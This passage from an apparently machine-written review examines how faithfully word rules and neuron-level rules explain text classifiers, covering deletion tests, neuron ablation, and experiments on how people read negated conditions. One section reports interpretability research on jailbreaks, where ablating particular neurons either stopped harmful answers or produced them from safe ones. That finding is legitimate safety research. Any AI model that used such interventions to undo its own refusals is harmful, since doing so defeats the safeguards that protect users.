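Gao and colleagues also tested whether the words behind the variables affect the classifier. For each text, they chose the active variable that contributed most to the scorecard and found the tokens where it was active. They deleted the words at those tokens and checked whether the classifier's score moved in the direction the rule predicted. As a control, they deleted the same number of random words from the same text.

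| Task | Moved as predicted: chosen words | Moved as predicted: random words |
|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 73.8% | 59.2% |
| Sentiment | 55.6% | 46.8% |
| Formality | 57.0% | 46.4% |
| IMDB | 51.5% | 39.0% |
| Toxicity | 59.4% | 37.9% |
| Sarcasm | 68.4% | 61.7% |

The chosen words did better in every task, by 12.5 percentage points on average, so the rules identify words that matter to the classifier. In one toxic comment, the variable "hate" was active at "dark" and "shameless". Deleting those two words changed the classifier's output to non-toxic, while deleting "won" and "best" did not.

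The effect is modest, however. On average, the classifier's score moved in the predicted direction 61% of the time, compared with 48% for random words. The test also counts any movement in the right direction, however small, even if the verdict stays the same. About 37% of the test texts were ineligible, for example because no variable was active or the deletion would have removed at least half the words.

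Deleting words can also change several variables at once. Removing "dark" and "shameless" switched off the "hate" variable and three others. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the test therefore does not isolate the causal effect of a single variable.

The procedure always chooses an active variable, so it never tests an absence condition such as "NOT bad", and no experiment in the appendices does either. The text reader sometimes switches on inactive variables, but only in the scorecard, and the classifier never runs with the changed values.

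There are two ways to fill this gap. One is to take texts with a positive verdict for which "NOT bad" holds, add a sentence that makes "bad" active, and compare the effect with that of adding a neutral sentence of the same length. The other is to change the hidden state directly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that the lens provides a direction for each word that is useful for interventions. An experimenter could push the hidden state in the direction of "bad" until the variable becomes active, then repeat this with unrelated words as a control. If only "bad" and similar words changed the verdict, the absence condition would have much better support.

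### What interventions on neurons show

Geng and colleagues call their experiments on the emotion classifier causal interventions, but these also change words in the text. They masked one word at a time and checked whether an active neuron switched off. This shows that the word affects the neuron, but not that the neuron affects the classifier's prediction, because they never changed a neuron directly.

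In the first two layers, neurons in the main rule for sadness depended mostly on common words such as "the", "i" and "of". In the last layer, they depended on words like "sad", "lost" and "depression". An optimism neuron in that layer switched off in 14 of 19 cases when the researchers masked "not" after the subject of a sentence. A word test for "not" could capture that dependence but would miss what the "not" applied to. Because masking only removes words, the experiment could not find neurons that depend on a word being missing.

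The last layer's rules classified 80.58% of test tweets correctly, and the classifier 80.59%. These figures measure accuracy, not fidelity, which is how often the rules agree with the classifier. If the rules and the classifier made their mistakes on completely different tweets, they would disagree on almost 39% of the test tweets. The true figure is probably much lower, but Geng and colleagues don't report it for this classifier.

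MechaRule, described by Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, changes the neurons themselves. It ablates a neuron, which here means replacing its value with an average one, and checks whether the model's answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The method has three main steps:

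1. Learn rules for when the model succeeds at a task, and use them to divide the prompts into two groups.
2. Search for neurons whose ablation changes the outcome for about a fifth or more of the prompts in either group.
3. For each of these neurons, learn a rule that predicts which prompts the ablation will affect.

Unlike the word rules, the final rules predict the effect of an intervention. One might be "IF the result is between 175 and 200, THEN ablating this neuron makes a correct answer wrong". Such a prediction can't be right just because two words tend to occur in the same texts.

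Sovrano and colleagues tested MechaRule on arithmetic and on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model give harmful answers. They found 1,749 influential neurons across three models. For 399 of these, the rule predicted the effect of ablation on new prompts with a correlation of at least 0.70. The other neurons also affected the models' answers, but the available conditions did not describe well enough when each one had an effect.

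To test whether the rules from the first step mattered, the researchers repeated the search with rules learned from shuffled outcomes. They found 124 neurons with good final rules, instead of 399. These 124 may still be real findings, because the last step used the real effects of ablation. When the researchers divided the prompts by the similarity of the model's hidden states, without using any rule, they found 342 neurons with good final rules. A good starting rule therefore helps, but most of the neurons with good rules could probably have been found without one.

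The test closest to text classification used 1,024 examples from HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose models that rely on overlapping words. In Qwen2-7B, which got 61.5% of the pairs right, the method found 29 neurons with rules, and 23 of the rules also held on new pairs. Ablating neurons only while the model produced its answer revealed no reliable neurons, so the researchers also had to ablate them while it processed the sentences.

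Their arithmetic results also suggest that J-Miner could find good predictors of a verdict while missing earlier activity that the verdict depends on. In Qwen2-7B, a gradient-based method placed 37 of its 50 most important neurons in layer 27, near the output, and none in layers 3 and 4. Ablation placed 42 of its top 50 in those two early layers. J-Miner uses the Jacobian lens, which also relies on gradients, and applies it only from layer 14 onwards. This problem is only a possibility for J-Miner, because the arithmetic results come from a different task and model.

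Sovrano and colleagues describe their results as evidence that a neuron is necessary under ablation. They do not claim that the neuron is sufficient, or that the rule is the only possible description of what it does. Replacing a neuron's real value with an average may also create a state that would never occur normally.

Ablation is poorly suited to detecting when an answer depends on missing activity. When a jailbreak had succeeded, ablating at least one of the neurons Sovrano and colleagues found stopped it in 97.6% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. When the model had given a safe answer, ablation produced a jailbreak in only 17.3% to 32.5% of cases. They suggest one possible explanation, that some safe answers occur because the activity that leads to a harmful answer is too weak. Ablation would not reveal this, because it replaces activity with an average value and does not deliberately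 switch on what is missing. Activating the missing process directly, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the "known answer" features, would be a better test.

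## How people read rules about absent words

Someone who reads the rule "IF battery AND NOT medication THEN electronics" has to work out whether it applies to a particular post, and then what it shows about the network. Most experiments on negation concern the first task. Absent words probably mislead readers more in the second, because a reader can apply an accurate rule perfectly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the network.

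### Working out whether a rule applies

A reader checking a post for "circuit" can stop at the first occurrence, but has to read the whole post to confirm that "medication" is missing. The nine-condition electronics rule excludes eight words, so anyone checking it by eye must keep all eight in mind or read the post several times.

Visual search has a similar asymmetry. People can find a circle with a line through it equally fast however many plain circles surround it, but they take longer to find a plain circle among circles with lines as the number of circles grows. Someone reading a rule could use a search function for most of the searching, but would still have to combine the results.

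Baron, Granot and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Logical Expressions with Negations*, tested that step on 205 professional software developers. Each short program set three variables, such as whether something was green, to true or false and joined them with AND or with OR. Zero to three of the variables had a NOT in front. The developers had to work out whether the program would print A or B.

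Participants nearly always answered correctly, so the researchers compared how long they took. One NOT slowed them down and a second slowed them further, but a third made no significant difference. Baron and colleagues think this is because three negated variables form a regular pattern. Expressions with a NOT on every variable or on none were quicker to read than mixed ones, even though both kinds averaged 1.5 negations. The nine-condition rule is mixed because it requires one word to be present and eight to be absent.

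The result is probably reliable, although each developer contributed several answers and the statistical tests seem to treat these as independent. Word rules could easily be harder to read than these programs, because the developers were used to logic and could see each variable's value just above the expression instead of searching a text for it. The researchers also chose colours and shapes so that nobody could guess the answer from its meaning, whereas a reader of word rules already has ideas about what "medication" suggests.

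In a second set of programs, the fastest expression to understand was a plain "p and q" that turned out false, which sent the program to its ELSE line. The equivalent "not (p and q)" took longer. This matters for rule lists because a list can often express an exclusion in either way:

- **Written absence:** IF battery AND NOT medication THEN electronics, ELSE IF medication THEN medicine, ELSE other
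- **Unwritten absence:** IF medication THEN medicine, ELSE IF battery THEN electronics, ELSE other

The two lists give the same output for every text. Based on the experiment, people should find the second easier to follow. But someone who looks only at its battery rule could think that every text containing "battery" is classified as electronics.

Double negatives were the hardest expressions, and the only ones with more than a few mistakes. Rule lists create them implicitly. In the first list, for example, a text reaches the medicine rule only if it does not both contain "battery" and lack "medication".

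Booth, Muise and Shah (2019), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, also tested negation. They measured how quickly, accurately and confidently people understood logical explanations for decisions in highway driving, emergency triage and a game. Negated connectives significantly affected comprehension, as did the subject area and the formula's size. A negated connective puts NOT in front of a whole combination, as in "NOT (medication AND doctor)", so the result may not carry over to a NOT in front of one word.

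The results of Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, are useful here, although the experiments did not vary negation. Participants used rules to recommend meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, so they could not rely on what they already knew. The study recruited 900 people for six experiments and analysed only the 367 who passed the practice questions, so the results describe people who could already follow rules fairly well.

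Each extra line in a set of rules added about one second to response time, while each new concept added about six. Repeating a condition in several rules had no significant effect. Participants were 8 to 13 seconds slower when the rules named a concept and defined it separately than when the rules spelled it out each time.

This is a reason for some caution about shortening the nine-condition rule by replacing "medication", "drug" and similar words with a single condition such as "no medical words". The reader would have to connect the new condition's name to a list of words. But "medical words" is a familiar idea, whereas the aliens' concepts were invented, so readers might have much less trouble with it. Lage and colleagues also ask whether familiarity matters.

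They also found that people took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer, and made more errors, on questions about a change to the input than on questions about what the system would recommend. An absence condition invites this kind of question because readers naturally take it to mean that the output would be different if the word were there.

### When a missing word is informative

A missing word tells us something about a text only if we had reason to expect it. Suppose that the four newsgroups are equally common, so a random post has a 25% chance of being about electronics. The word frequencies in this table are invented:

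| Word | Electronics posts with the word | Medicine posts with the word | Cryptography and space posts with the word | Chance of electronics if present | Chance of electronics if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| medication | 0.5% | 10% | 0.5% | 4% | 25.6% |
| concept | 3% | 3% | 3% | 25% | 25% |
| people | 10% | 45% | 45% | 7% | 35% |

For "medication", the last figure is 99.5 / (99.5 + 90 + 99.5 + 99.5). The word's absence barely changes the odds because most medicine posts don't contain it either. The absence of "people" is more informative, since nearly half the posts in the other groups contain it. The absence of "concept" doesn't change the odds, because the word is equally common in every group.

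The other conditions in a rule can change which words a reader expects. Suppose a post contains "battery" and is equally likely to be about electronics or about a pacemaker. If 40% of pacemaker posts contain "medication", the absence of that word raises the chance of electronics from 50% to 62%. In "battery AND NOT medication", the first condition therefore makes the second informative. In the nine-condition rule, the word that must be present is "used", which gives no reason to expect "concept".

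Even when a word's absence is informative, it is evidence about the post, not about the network. But the frequencies in the table show why "medication = 0" is easy to misread. The word's absence is very weak evidence that a post is about electronics, even though its presence is strong evidence that the post isn't. The condition makes more sense as an exception that didn't apply than as a reason for choosing electronics.

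"Medication = 0" may be more misleading than "concept = 0". Most readers can think of a reason why a network would look for "medication", so they may not ask whether it does. "Concept = 0" is puzzling enough to make them suspicious.

### Biases that could affect readers

Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*, discuss twenty biases that could distort how people understand rules. Several of them could make absence conditions worse:

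- **Misreading "and":** In one experiment, about a quarter of participants took "and" to mean that either condition was enough. Someone who read "used AND NOT concept" this way would think that it covers nearly every post.
- **Confusing a rule with its inverse:** In the table, 99.5% of electronics posts lack "medication", but only 25.6% of the posts that lack it are about electronics. A reader who mixes up the two figures would greatly overrate the condition.
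- **Unit bias:** People tend to give each item in a set similar weight. Eight of the nine conditions in the electronics rule are absences, so the rule appears to be mostly about missing words. If each of the eight words occurred independently in 3% of posts, all eight conditions together would exclude only about 22% of posts. If "used" occurred in 10%, that one condition would exclude 90%.

These are predictions about how people would read rules, based on evidence from other tasks. The experiment on unit bias, for example, measured how much people ate when food came in larger pieces. The biases can also work against each other. People sometimes prefer a rule with an extra irrelevant condition because it seems to contain more information, but weak evidence for a conclusion can make them believe it less. We therefore can't tell from the review whether adding "concept = 0" would make a rule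 more or less convincing.

Kliegr and colleagues suggest countering unit bias by showing how many examples in the whole dataset meet each condition. If "concept" occurred in 3% of the 1,579 test posts, "concept = 0" would hold for about 1,532 of them, and a reader could see how few posts the condition excludes. But this number could make a useful condition look worthless, because the few posts it excludes may be exactly the ones the rule would otherwise get wrong. It would be more helpful to print the rule's correct and incorrect cases with and without each condition.

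Kliegr and colleagues also discuss negation, though it is not one of the twenty biases. They cite experiments in which negation slowed reasoning, and others in which people later forgot that a statement had been negative. Forgetting the NOT would be particularly bad here, because the reader would remember "medication" as a sign of electronics. Kliegr and colleagues recommend that rule learners avoid negation where feasible in rules meant for people. They call this advice precautionary and say that research on negation in machine learning is "urgently needed".

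### The case for absence conditions

The advice to avoid negation seems too strong for absences that a reader would expect a rule to mention. Doctors routinely report pertinent negatives such as "no fever", a useful detail in a note about suspected flu because fever would have been likely. People also have less trouble with a negative statement when the context makes it natural, as when someone says that scuba diving isn't very dangerous with the right equipment.

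Some categories are defined by what a text lacks. Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to find discharge notes that omit instructions for further care. The rule "IF follow-up = 0 THEN incomplete" is short and easy to understand. A rule made only of presence conditions would be a much worse explanation, because it would have to list things that incomplete notes happen to contain.

The comparison with doctors is limited, because "no fever" means that somebody checked, whereas the condition "fever = 0" can hold for a note whose author never considered fever.

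Rules that mention an absent word can also draw attention to something people tend to miss. Pigeons learned a task much more easily when a black dot marked the rewarded trials than when it marked the unrewarded ones. Psychologists call this the feature-positive effect and have found it in adult humans too. The effect concerns learning from examples, so it suggests that someone looking through a network's electronics posts would be unlikely to notice a missing word without help. It doesn't show that people struggle with an absence once a rule has pointed it out.

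A rule should probably include an absence condition when the rule is short, the reader would otherwise expect the word, and an insertion test shows that the word changes the network's output. "Medication" might qualify in a rule about batteries. "Concept" would need very strong test results to belong in the electronics rule.

### What users say about explanations of text classifiers

In *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024) compared rules with lists of important words as explanations for a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They asked 42 people to classify reviews with and without explanations, rate four kinds of explanation from 1 to 5, and choose the one they trusted most.

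| Explanation | Form | Average satisfaction | Most trusted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | word weights for the whole classifier | 3.04 | 27 of 39 |
| Decision tree | rules for the whole classifier | 2.96 | 9 of 39 |
| Anchors | rule for similar texts | 2.62 | 1 of 39 |
| LIME | word weights for one text | 2.55 | 2 of 39 |

People generally classified reviews faster with rules than with word weights, and fastest with Anchors, but only one person trusted Anchors most. People's comments suggest that they trusted explanations whose words seemed related to films. Whether the words seem relevant is a poor test of whether an explanation describes the classifier. People using that test would prefer "medication = 0" to "concept = 0" whatever the network does.

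The faster responses don't show that people understood the classifier better either. Participants had to judge the review themselves, and a few telling words could help with that even if the classifier didn't use them.

Cesarini and colleagues also conclude that explanations based on word weights have higher fidelity than rules. Logistic regression agreed with the classifier on at least 99% of reviews, while the decision tree agreed on 76% to 88%, depending on vocabulary size. But the classifier was also a linear model that adds up weighted words, which gave logistic regression a large advantage. The gap might be smaller or reversed for a network that responds to combinations of words.

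The study doesn't separate absence conditions from other conditions. A decision tree can test for missing words and Anchors can't, but the two also differ in length and scope, so we can't attribute the difference in ratings to absence conditions. The survey of LENp and the study of concept rules for AI judges don't isolate absence conditions either.

### An experiment that would isolate absence conditions

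The two versions of the battery list would be a good starting point for an experiment, because they give identical outputs and only one contains a written absence. Each participant would see one version and a set of short posts, and would say what the list outputs for each post. Differences in speed and accuracy between the versions would show how hard the written absence is to apply. The version with it is one condition longer, so the experiment should also measure the effect of adding a presence condition.

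A second part would test what people conclude about the network. Everyone would learn that the rules imitate a network's outputs on a collection of posts. Half would then see "IF battery AND NOT medication THEN electronics", and half would see the same rule with "concept" in place of "medication". The question would be what the network does if someone adds the excluded word to a post about batteries:

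1. It changes its answer.
2. It keeps its answer.
3. The rule doesn't provide enough information to tell.

The third answer is correct, because a rule can match the network's predictions on the collection without showing how the network responds to an altered post. If many more people chose the first answer for "medication" than for "concept", they would be judging the network by what makes sense to them. Another group could see insertion test results beside each condition, to find out whether they correct the mistake.

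The study would need to be larger than the one on film reviews. It would need about 150 people in each group, if each person answered one question, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75% correct answers. Asking participants to recall the rule a week later would show how many had forgotten the NOT.

Asking people how well they understood a rule about absent words would not be enough to show that they understood it. In *Comprehension and metacomprehension of negated text*, readers who practised recalling a passage with a negated concept thought they understood it better, but their understanding had not improved.
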